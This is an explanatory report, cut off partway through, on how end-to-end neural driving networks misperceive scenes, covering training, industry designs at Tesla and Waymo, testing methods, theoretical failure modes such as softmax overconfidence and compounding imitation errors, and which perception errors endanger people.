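# How end-to-end driving networks misread the road, and which of their errors endanger people

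## How a neural network drives a car

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that turns a car's sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking. Engineers train it as a single system, mostly on recordings of people driving. Such networks already steer cars on public roads, some supervised by a human driver and some with nobody at the wheel. They make mistakes of perception, which is the task of working out what is around the car, where it is and how it is moving. A network can miss a real object, report an object that is not there, follow a road that exists only in a picture, or mistake a mattress for a parked van. Many of these errors leave the car driving correctly, but some have killed people. Whether an error is dangerous depends a good deal on how the network turns an image into a movement of the wheel, which is easiest to see in a small, old, well-documented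 network.

### One camera frame, layer by layer

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a network to turn the raw pixels of one front-facing camera into steering commands (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). NVIDIA called the system PilotNet. A follow-up paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), describes its nine layers.

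The network receives each frame as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel, one for brightness and two for colour. The first layer only rescales these numbers by a fixed rule. The next five layers are convolutional. Each has a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a right-leaning bright line on dark asphalt. The network then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation, so that each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Networks of this type usually set negative sums to zero before passing the map on. Without this step or something like it, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can.

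PilotNet's first three convolutional layers use filters five pixels square that move two pixels at a time, and the last two use filters three pixels square that move one at a time. Each number in the first layer's output depends on a patch of the image 5 pixels wide. Each number in the fifth layer's output depends on a patch 61 pixels wide, large enough to include a stretch of kerb or the back of a car. These later numbers are the network's internal features, and no engineer chose what they should respond to. Three fully connected layers, in which every sum uses every number from the layer before, reduce the features to one output, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. The output is 0 for driving straight ahead and 0.02 for a bend with a radius of 50 metres.

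PilotNet's designers roughly intended five layers to process the image and three to steer, but *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* says that end-to-end training leaves no hard boundary between the two groups. No number inside the network has to represent a lane or a pedestrian.

Newer driving networks often supplement or replace convolutional layers with transformers, the design behind today's language models. *Improving AV Perception Through Transformative Machine Learning*, from the driverless-car developer Motional, explains that a convolutional filter picks up local patterns, while a transformer can relate distant parts of an image. The transformer updates the features of each image patch with a weighted sum of the features of other patches, and the weights depend on what the patches contain. A brake light on the left can therefore change how the network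 treats a gap on the right.

### What training does to the weights

The weights start out random, and so does the steering. Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is, the loss. For steering, a common choice is the mean squared difference between the network's output ŷ and the human driver's command y over N recorded frames:

L(w) = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

If the human steered at 0.020 and the network gave 0.015, the squared error is 0.000025. The training program uses the chain rule to work backwards from that error through the layers and find whether slightly increasing each weight w would raise or lower the loss L. It then uses gradient descent to change each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. After many such steps, the network steers much as the recorded drivers did, at least on roads like the ones they drove.

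For recognising objects, the right answers come from images that people or software have labelled in advance, with each box marked as a pedestrian, a lorry or another object. The network gives a probability to each class on a fixed list, and the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. A confident correct answer (p = 0.9) has a loss of 0.11, and a confident wrong one (p = 0.1) has a loss of 2.3.

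In imitation learning, a network learns to match recorded human steering, without anyone labeling the images. Bojarski and colleagues reported that their network learned to detect useful road features with the human steering angle as its only training signal. They also saw an advantage in letting the network's internal parts adjust to the final result, because engineers then don't have to choose intermediate goals, such as finding lane markings, that may not be what driving requires. The drawback is that the loss rewards matching the human's steering, whatever the reason for the match.

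Training a network to minimise squared error can also teach it to average two safe manoeuvres into a dangerous one. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left with a steering value of +0.02 and half passed it on the right with −0.02, the answer with the lowest squared error is 0, which steers the car straight into the obstacle. One way to avoid this is to have the network learn a probability for each manoeuvre in a large fixed set and choose from that set. VADv2, a later research system, works this way, according to the short review of the field in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

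### One street in two designs

For most of the history of self-driving cars, engineers built modular pipelines instead of end-to-end networks, with separate stages for perception, tracking, prediction and planning. A car of either design might be travelling at 40 km/h along a street with vans parked on each side when a man comes out from between two of them, 25 metres ahead. He is dragging a trolley carrying a mattress that hides most of his body. At that speed, the car would reach him in a little over two seconds.

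In the modular pipeline, the perception stage adds an entry to a list: unknown object, 25 metres ahead, at the kerb. Tracking matches the entry with earlier frames and determines that the object is moving towards the lane at walking pace. Prediction estimates that it will be in front of the car in 1.5 seconds. The planner, which chooses the path and speed, then brakes. If perception instead labels the object, a mattress, as part of a parked van, an engineer can later find the label "parked vehicle" in the log and identify which stage failed. A later stage may also catch the error during the drive if it has a rule that measured motion outweighs the label. But another rule may treat parked vehicles as stationary, in which case the wrong label passes through every remaining stage. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a modular pipeline, so a readable log does not guarantee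 that errors are corrected in time.

The end-to-end network takes in the same frames and outputs a path. If the car fails to slow, engineers have the frames, the network's internal features and a path that runs straight on, but no explicit label such as "parked vehicle". To correct the fault, they collect similar scenes, add them to the training data and retrain the network, or they put a separate check between the network and the wheels. However, the network doesn't have to decide what an object is. Features that partly suggest a van and partly suggest a pedestrian can both reach the last layers, and the car may slow down without identifying which it is. In a pipeline where the perception stage passes on only its best guess, that uncertainty is lost.

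Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), said in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* that Tesla used to work with explicit modules because they were much easier to debug. A main reason it gave them up, he said, was that the interface between perception and planning loses critical information. Elluswamy has a commercial interest in this view, but researchers report a similar gain. *UniTeD* (2026), which presents a network of that name, reports that joining perception and planning in one trained system raised the score by 2.8 points over a version that kept them apart. The score is PDMS, a composite mark out of 100 for planned paths. It is an average over a benchmark, so it doesn't show how either version would treat the mattress.

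### From ALVINN to language models

End-to-end driving is older than PilotNet. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented ALVINN, a small network that computed a steering direction from a camera image and laser range readings. PilotNet's direct ancestor was DAVE, a convolutional network fed by a pair of cameras. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the NVIDIA team thought it far from certain that a DAVE-like system would succeed on public roads. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes how other groups soon added memory from frame to frame and cameras all around the car.

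Researchers then moved from predicting the steering angle to predicting a path, and began to restore some of the pipeline's structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats UniAD (2023) as the turning point. UniAD has parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but they form one network, and training adjusts all of them to improve the final plan. Information passes between the parts as queries, which *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes as the interfaces connecting them. Each query is a list of learned numbers, and one may come to represent a particular car ahead. Because queries are numbers rather than finished labels, the training signal can pass back through them from the path to the pixels.

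UniAD is a hybrid, a network that engineers train as a whole but that still outputs objects and lanes. In simplified form, its loss is L = L(plan) + a · L(objects) + b · L(lanes), where a and b set how much the extra outputs count. An engineer can check whether the network detected the man with the mattress, but cannot assume that the planned path depends on that detection. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) shows a case from a driving simulator in which TransFuser++, a hybrid with camera and lidar, correctly detects a vehicle blocking the road but plans to drive on at full speed and hits it.

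Vision-language-action models, the latest branch, start as models that already handle images and text and are then trained to drive. SimLingo, one of the systems that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested, uses a single front camera and can describe the scene in words. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, built a research prototype called EMMA on Google's Gemini. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* explains that EMMA takes camera images and a text that gives the route command and the car's recent motion, and returns points for the car to drive through. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's researchers named weak spatial reasoning and heavy computing needs as obstacles to using EMMA on the road.

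### What the companies disclose

The companies differ first in their sensors. A camera records brightness and colour but not distance, so software has to work distance out, either by comparing images from two cameras set well apart or by learning depth cues from huge numbers of images. A researcher quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* thinks Tesla probably uses learned cues, since its front cameras are too close together for the other method. Lidar measures distance directly by sending out a laser pulse and timing the echo. The distance is the speed of light times the delay, divided by two, so the echo from a wall 30 metres away arrives after 200 billionths of a second. Radar does the same with radio waves, but it also measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026)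 calls all three sensors indispensable. Tesla relies on cameras, and its *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* confirms that its cars for Europe and the Middle East carry no radar. Whether cameras are enough is disputed, and this report returns to that question when it covers the trials of safeguards.

Tesla's fullest account of its network comes from two talks by Ashok Elluswamy. In the first, in October 2025, he said that the car no longer performs explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries, and that one large network takes in video and produces the next action. The second, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), listed the inputs as camera video, maps, navigation, the car's own motion and audio. To illustrate the scale, he estimated that 30 seconds of this input comes to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network has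 to compress into two, one for the next steering action and one for the next acceleration. He warned that in doing so the network might learn to treat shaking branches as the reason to brake. The same network can also report vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries or an explanation in plain words. In the earlier talk, Elluswamy called these outputs auxiliary, useful for debugging and for learning the right action, and said that only the control actions ultimately matter in the car.

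Outsiders can check little of this. Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, an undated company page that was still online in July 2026, describes 48 networks that output objects and road layout, with separate algorithms that plan a path through the result. That is hard to reconcile with a single network that turns camera images into driving commands, though the page may be out of date. Tesla has not published the code or weights that would show which description is right. The newest version of the software, v15, reached its first customers in November 2026. Elon Musk says it has about ten times as many parameters (weights) as the previous version, but techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* notes that Tesla has not published the number. According to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions but gives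 no absolute figures. The driving network now generates the street view on the driver's screen, but Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) cautions that this view does not perfectly match what the sensors detect.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A second part, a vision-language model trained with Gemini, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder combines the two, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The training signal runs through the whole system, but the system also outputs objects and road elements, and a separate onboard validation layer checks every proposed path. Waymo says this layer applies physical limits and traffic law and can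 reject a path that risks a collision.

Understanding AI argues that the two designs are closer on paper than the companies' rhetoric suggests. Both companies train end to end, and both can output objects. They differ most clearly in how they use those objects. Tesla presents them as aids to training and debugging, while Waymo also uses them to support a check that can overrule the planner. Outsiders also cannot judge how much protection this check gives. Waymo does not disclose in either post how often the check rejects a path or how far it depends on the same list of objects as the planner. If it depends heavily on that list, both could miss an object that the list omits. Waymo also has an interest in the argument. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes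 that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with its head start.

Axios groups Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, with Tesla among the developers whose networks turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company aims to build one large model that adapts quickly to each customer's needs, instead of a separate network for every application. An outsider cannot tell from this development strategy what checks the model's commands go through before they reach a particular car's brakes.

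### Who is watching, and how to test

The same network can work under two arrangements. In driver assistance (level 2), a human must supervise and be ready to take over at any time. Tesla tells buyers of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that, despite the name, the system does not make the car autonomous. In driverless operation (level 4), the system has to cope without a human driver in the car, as it does in Waymo's taxis and some of Tesla's. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) counts 1.48 million active subscriptions to the supervised system and lists six metropolitan areas, all in Texas and Florida, where Tesla is expanding unsupervised taxis; its San Francisco Bay Area service still has a safety driver. Elluswamy said that v15 would bring the taxis' software to customers' cars, techAU reports.

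Whether a car has a human supervisor greatly affects what can be learned about network errors from its crashes. If a supervised car misses an object, its driver may still prevent a crash, so a crash usually means that both the network and the driver failed. A driverless car's record is better evidence of how the system performs, but it doesn't isolate the network's errors if a validation layer checks the network's output.

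Tests can mislead in a similar way. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the network recorded data and compare its output with what the human driver did, but that output doesn't affect the next frame. If a network's steering would move the car 10 centimetres to the right every second, the error never grows in this test, because every frame was recorded from the middle of the lane. On a road, the car would be a metre off after ten seconds, and its camera would show a view that perhaps no recorded driver ever had. In a closed-loop test, run in simulation or on a track, the car's actions affect what it sees next. Waymo compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, in which the traffic moves but doesn't react to you. Tesla's Elluswamy likewise said that open-loop performance may look amazing and still not carry over to how the car drives.

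UniAD shows why the type of test matters when judging a result. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* notes that UniAD's developers validated it only in open loop. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator benchmark, a later reimplementation of UniAD scored 45.8 out of 100 and TransFuser++ scored 84.2, according to Gerstenecker and colleagues. Reimplementations can perform worse than the original, so part of the gap may not be due to UniAD itself.

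Both companies now run closed-loop tests in simulators that are themselves neural networks. Tesla's simulator generates the next frames for eight cameras from the previous scene and the car's action. Engineers can use it to replay an old failure, such as passing too close to a pedestrian with a dog at night, with new software, or to make a neighbouring car cut in. This improves on replaying recordings, but the simulator learns from the same recordings as the driving network, according to Elluswamy. He expects it to extrapolate to situations beyond them. Only a comparison with the real object could show whether the simulator correctly renders something the fleet has hardly ever filmed.

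## Why these networks misread scenes: the theoretical arguments

There are several reasons to expect mistakes from a driving network besides a lack of recordings of rare scenes. Some concern how a classifier turns scores into probabilities, or the loss of distance information in a camera image. Others concern what a network learns by copying human drivers. Much of the supporting mathematics and many of the experiments come from systems that don't drive, so it isn't obvious how much of each argument applies to cars.

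### A fixed list of answers

A network that recognises objects ends by computing a score z for each class on its list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = e^z(k) / Σ e^z(j)

Suppose the list is car, pedestrian and cyclist, and the scores are 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Apart from rounding, they always sum to one, so all of the probability goes to classes on the list, whatever is in front of the camera.

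A sofa in the lane has a boxy outline, a straight lower edge and a shadow underneath, and the features that respond to those things raise the score for "car". If the scores come out at 4, 2 and 1 again, the network gives "car" a probability of 84%. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so it discards how strong the evidence was. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 also give 84%. The probability therefore can't distinguish an object that looks very like a car from one that looks like nothing on the list but is closest to a car.

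*GIM* (2020) maps how a classifier's last layer divides the feature space into one region per class, with regions that extend well past the training examples. A network trained on three classes confidently assigned examples from a fourth to class 3. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), a classifier of handwritten digits classified random noise with 91% confidence.

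But the same paper found that networks tend to be more confident about images they classify correctly than about mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that this plain confidence value scored between 75% and 99% at detecting unfamiliar images, depending on the dataset and the network. Those tests did not include images designed to deceive the network. Networks tend to be overconfident, but a system can still catch some of its own bad guesses by checking for low confidence.

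Engineers can also train a network to handle unfamiliar objects. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) describes methods that train the network on images from outside its list of classes, teaching it either to spread its probability evenly over the listed classes or to put the images in an extra class. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) describes a method that needs no retraining. It measures how far each output lies from the average correct output for a class and labels the input "unknown" beyond a set distance. That should catch odd mixtures of probabilities, but because the method uses the softmax output, it would still accept a sofa whose probabilities match those of a typical car.

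Labelling the sofa "car" may be the safer error, since the planner will then try to steer around it. Many object detectors can also label a patch of the image as containing nothing of interest, so they may miss an unfamiliar object entirely. An end-to-end network that outputs only a path has no list of classes, but it must still produce a path for every frame, and a loss that rewards matching the human's steering doesn't train it to signal when it can't interpret the scene.

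Another sensor can remove the need for the list. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) use radar in a simulated car to detect solid objects of any kind. Their system ignores radar echoes away from the planned path so that roadside clutter doesn't keep triggering the brakes.

### What a flat image leaves out

A camera flattens the scene, and simple geometry shows what goes missing. An object's height in the image is

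image height = focal length × object height / distance

If a picture of a child is 0.6 metres tall and stands 6 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it appears 100 pixels high in the image. A real child who is 1.2 metres tall and 12 metres away appears the same height, so no amount of training can teach a network to tell the two apart by their height in a single frame.

The rest of the frame often distinguishes the picture from the real child. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and both objects stand on it, the bottom of the picture appears 250 pixels below the horizon and the child's feet only 125. This cue depends on the object standing on the road. A picture on the back of a van, with its lower edge 75 centimetres above the road, would match the real child in position as well as in height.

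Motion gives the car more information. If the car moves two metres closer and nothing else moves, the picture grows to 150 pixels and the child to 120. Since the car measures its own speed, it can work out the distance from the rate of growth. This gets harder when the other object may be moving too. A picture 6 metres ahead that the car approaches at 5 metres per second produces the same sequence of heights as a child 12 metres ahead that it approaches at 10. The car would reach either one in 1.2 seconds, so it can estimate the time to impact with a single camera without knowing the distance, but it can't tell from the heights alone how hard to brake. Stopping short of the child takes a deceleration of about 4.2 m/s², twice what the car needs to avoid the van.

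A car with two cameras side by side can estimate distance without waiting for anything to move. An object's position shifts between the two images by the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the distance. For cameras 30 centimetres apart, the shift is 50 pixels for the picture and 25 for the child. The method becomes less accurate with distance. At 60 metres the shift is only 5 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the estimate to 50 or 75 metres. Cameras mounted closer together lose accuracy at shorter range.

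A lidar echo returns from the picture after 40 billionths of a second and from the child after 80, and the pattern of echoes would also show that the picture is flat. Lidar reveals much less about what an object is. A cardboard cut-out 12 metres away would return an echo after the same time as a child at that distance. Radar doesn't identify an object's class either, but it gives the velocity that camera detections lack, so according to Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, a system that combines radar and camera has both class and velocity.

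The loss of depth therefore strictly limits what a network can infer from one image from one camera, but it limits a moving car with several sensors much less. A network that takes in video receives motion cues, but training may not have taught it to use them. A later section describes tests in which pictures fooled real cars.

### Cues that happen to work

During training, a network learns to use any cue that lowers the loss. If nearly every pedestrian in the recordings is on a pavement or a zebra crossing, a striped road surface predicts a pedestrian almost as well as legs do. A network that relies on this shortcut will perform well when people use the crossings but will fail when someone crosses in the middle of the block.

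The best-known demonstration concerns texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and four convolutional networks on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, classified the cat as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

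The cause lay largely in the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every training image the surface of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, the same ResNet-50 design went from classifying by shape 22% of the time to 81%. They also tested a network that could only use patches 9 pixels wide, and it still had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network can evidently do well on that test without using whole objects, so it's unsurprising that training didn't make networks rely on them.

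Later work has cast doubt on the claim about texture, but not on the idea of shortcuts. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the mixed images spread the borrowed texture over the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Their test removes one kind of cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. A basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut the image into a fine grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes such as a wheel or an ear, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. This suggests that the basic network depended on local shapes more than on the shape of the whole object. With a modern training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% on the shuffled images, and the newer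 ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the mixed images were hard even for people to recognise. Using cleaner images and a different score, they measured ResNet-50's preference for texture at 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original images. OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, preferred shape.

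Recent papers don't all agree. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard networks still rely more on texture than on shape, and that adding language to the training increases their reliance on shape. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), models that also learn to generate images rely much more on shape than traditional convolutional networks do. Both results come from images with conflicting cues, so some of Kim and colleagues' objections may apply to them too.

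The texture figures can't be assumed to hold for driving networks, because the shortcuts a network learns depend on its training data. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for everyday photographs relied mostly on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Researchers therefore have to measure which shortcuts a driving network uses, as some have done in tests with unusual road objects.

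### Small steering errors that grow

On the road, unlike in an open-loop test, one steering error can lead to the next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a network chooses a different action from the human driver in a fraction ε of the steps along the human's own route, and each bad step costs at most 1. Over T steps, the extra cost compared with the human can be as high as

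T²ε

T is squared because one mistake can lead to many others. The first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a chance of about ε at each. It may take the car to a place that no human driver recorded, where every remaining step, up to T of them, can also go wrong. The bound is therefore about T × ε × T, or εT².

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 600 steps in a minute. If it made one mistake in 100,000 steps and mistakes had no after-effects, it would average 0.006 mistakes a minute. The bound allows up to 3.6. Over two minutes, the average without after-effects doubles to 0.012, while the bound quadruples to 14.4.

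This bound is a worst case, but some problems do behave this badly, so it can't be improved in general, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) interprets the square as the inability to recover from a mistake. Much of driving is more forgiving. A car that has drifted 20 centimetres from the middle of its lane is still in its lane, and a small correction brings it back. Ross and colleagues proved that the cost grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from a slip within a few steps and the network's error rate stays low in the situations its own driving leads to.

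Their training method, DAgger, is aimed at the second condition. The network drives, an expert gives the right action for each point, and the engineers add those answers to the training data and retrain. They tried it on a racing game. On a public road, a half-trained network would make its mistakes among other people, so the method is better suited to simulators and test tracks. A supervising driver who takes over from a driver-assistance system supplies similar corrections, but only when the driver notices a problem.

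Theorists still disagree about how fast the cost of an imitating network's errors grows with the length of the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation with the −log p loss can reduce this growth to linear. If the total possible cost stays fixed however long the task is, the growth can disappear. Their result assumes, among other things, that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the expert. In their experiments, a simulated walking robot and an Atari game player did no worse on longer tasks.

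Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion for actions such as steering, which can take any value in a range. If the imitator is smooth and always gives the same answer to the same input, its errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that would settle down if left alone. They found that an imitator can avoid this by committing to several actions at a time, generating actions with a diffusion model (which refines random noise), or learning from demonstrations that are spread widely enough.

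PilotNet outputs a single steering value per frame, so it is close to the kind of imitator that the theorem shows can go wrong. A network that chooses from a fixed set of manoeuvres is less like that imitator. Many newer systems output a path several seconds long, which could bring the benefit of committing to several actions at once, but a car that replans many times a second follows only the beginning of each path and may lose much of that benefit. The two theorems show why a low error on recorded data is weak evidence of how well a network will drive, and how a trivial misjudgement can lead to a view of the road that the network perceives less accurately. Neither shows that keeping a car in its lane is one of the hard problems.

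### Copying the symptom of braking

Imitation can also go wrong when a network copies the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network whose input includes it may learn to brake when the light is on. This gives a low training loss but is useless on the road, where the light stays off until something else applies the brakes. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to brake in response to the scene ahead, such as a pedestrian in the road.

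The dashboard example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also ran real tests on simple control tasks and Atari games, giving the network its previous action as an additional input. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted the expert's moves on recordings it hadn't trained on better than the network without it, but played the game worse.

They also cite results from a driving simulator based on the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions matched held-out human driving better than one that didn't. But when it drove, its distance score was little more than half as high and it had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The spread around both collision figures was wide, so the exact ratio matters less than the fact that the networks ranked in opposite order on the two kinds of test.

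A car's own speed can mislead a network in the same way as the dashboard light. In the previous section's example of the man with the mattress, "carry on at 40 km/h" is the correct answer in almost every earlier frame of the drive. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this reliance on the car's current speed driving by inertia. It attributes the problem partly to nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings in which the car mostly goes straight, but more to designs that mix the car's speed into the image features early. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) cites earlier studies in which planners earned competitive benchmark scores using the car's own motion and its navigation commands, without any images.

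LeCun and colleagues were the first to report the problem, according to *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025), and they avoided it by steering from a single frame. But a single frame contains no motion, which is one of the few cues that distinguish a picture of a child at 6 metres from a real child at 12 metres.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let networks use the car's past motion without relying on it too heavily. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several, including randomly hiding that motion during training and letting the network learn from its own driving in reconstructed scenes. Tang and colleagues use two branches, one of which plans from the scene without knowing the car's speed, and a further stage that weighs the two plans. *CausalVAD* (2026) tests a network by giving it a false speed,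 such as zero or 100 metres per second, and checking whether the plan follows that speed or the images. The paper reports that its own network passed. A network that failed this test would clearly be relying on the speed it was given instead of the images, but passing doesn't rule out other errors, such as reacting too slowly to a man stepping out between two vans.

### Scenes the fleet has never filmed

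More data helps with all of these problems, but only slowly when the remaining errors come from many different kinds of rare scenes.

Suppose a car meets 100 kinds of odd scene once per million kilometres each, 1,000 kinds once per 10 million, 10,000 kinds once per 100 million and 100,000 kinds once per billion. It then meets a scene from each group once every 10,000 kilometres on average. If a kind occurs p times per kilometre, the chance that a fleet has not recorded it after n kilometres is about e^(−np).

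After 10 million kilometres, the fleet has seen nearly every kind of scene in the most common group, about 63% of the next, 10% of the third and 1% of the rarest. A car then meets a kind of scene that is new to the fleet about 2.3 times every 10,000 kilometres. After 100 million kilometres, the rate falls to about 1.3, so ten times as much data removes less than half of the surprises. The argument assumes that there are more and more kinds of scene at lower and lower frequencies. If all odd scenes were equally rare, the rate would fall much faster once the fleet had driven far enough. Nobody has a complete list of kinds of scene to test this assumption against, though roads look that way to most drivers.

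A network may not learn a scene that the fleet has recorded only once. If thirty frames show a mattress on a trolley and three million show ordinary traffic, the thirty carry about a hundred-thousandth of the weight in the average loss and can have almost no effect on training. Engineers can search the recordings for such rare scenes and repeat them during training, but only if the fleet has filmed one.

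Advocates of scale reply, with good reason, that a network can handle a kind of scene it has never met, just as a person can. A network trained to predict the next frames of a video can learn from every pixel, including those that show unnamed objects. Representing a mattress on a trolley as a solid object that moves as one piece helps the network predict its motion, and avoiding the mattress requires little more information than that. Networks can also learn about rare scenes from language, because internet text and captions mention sofas on motorways far more often than any one fleet films them. The shape preference of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 is consistent with this argument, as is Burgert and colleagues' finding that models trained on images and language together came closest to people in the cues they used. However, these results concern photographs of objects, and it is still an inference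 that they apply to braking.

Oh and Lee tested a small part of that step. They trained five vision-language models, with one to seven billion parameters, to watch accident videos and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed. One version of each model first had to write a counterfactual, an account of how the accident would not have happened without its cause. This made one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, more cautious overall. Its share of correct answers rose from 22% to 46% where the right choice was to stop, but fell from 59% to 45% where it was to keep speed.

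Oh and Lee hid objects in the videos to test whether the reasoning depended on the images. People changed their decisions only when the hidden object was the cause of the danger, while the models' decisions changed about as often when it was irrelevant. These are small models tested on recorded video, and a much larger one might do better, but the result is a reason not to treat a sensible explanation as proof that the model used the images.

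The two camps disagree mostly about one number, the share of new kinds of scene that a network handles correctly the first time. In the invented example, with 1.3 surprises per 10,000 kilometres, a network that gets 99% of them right fails about once every 790,000 kilometres. At 99.99%, it fails about once every 79 million. Softmax, the camera formula and the bounds on imitation are all compatible with either figure. They also don't account for the consequences of a failure, so braking for a cardboard box would count the same as driving into the man with the mattress.

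## Telling tolerable errors from disastrous ones

A driving system can make many perception errors on an ordinary trip and still drive well. An error is tolerable if the car still drives safely, and disastrous if it leads to a serious collision unless something else intervenes, such as a human driver or a separate emergency brake. The same mistake can be either, depending on where the object is, how fast the car is travelling and what the planner does with the wrong information.

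Most errors seem tolerable. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues compared the output of detection and tracking systems with labelled recordings from the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. Stricter thresholds would lower those figures, and recordings of ordinary traffic contain few emergencies.

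### Six kinds of error

| Error | A tolerable case | A disastrous case |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A parked car in a side street that the route passes by | A stopped lorry in the car's own motorway lane |
| Ghost object | A pedestrian reported on the pavement while the car waits at a red light | A vehicle reported just ahead at motorway speed, with a real lorry close behind |
| Wrong class | A van labelled as a lorry, which the planner gives the same room | A person stepping into the road labelled as part of a parked van |
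| Wrong position or size | A car beyond the central barrier placed a metre too far away | A lorry's box that leaves out the steel beams sticking out behind it |
| Wrong speed | A car far behind reported as slightly slower than it is | A stationary car ahead reported as moving with the traffic |
| Unstable label | A distant roadside object that switches between "sign" and "pole" | A crossing pedestrian whose changing label erases the record of their movement |

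Misclassifying an object does harm mainly by making the planner apply the wrong rule, such as one that assumes parked vehicles stay where they are. If the planner would treat the correct and incorrect classes the same way, the error hardly matters. In tests described in the next section, systems misperceived parked cars and still avoided them.

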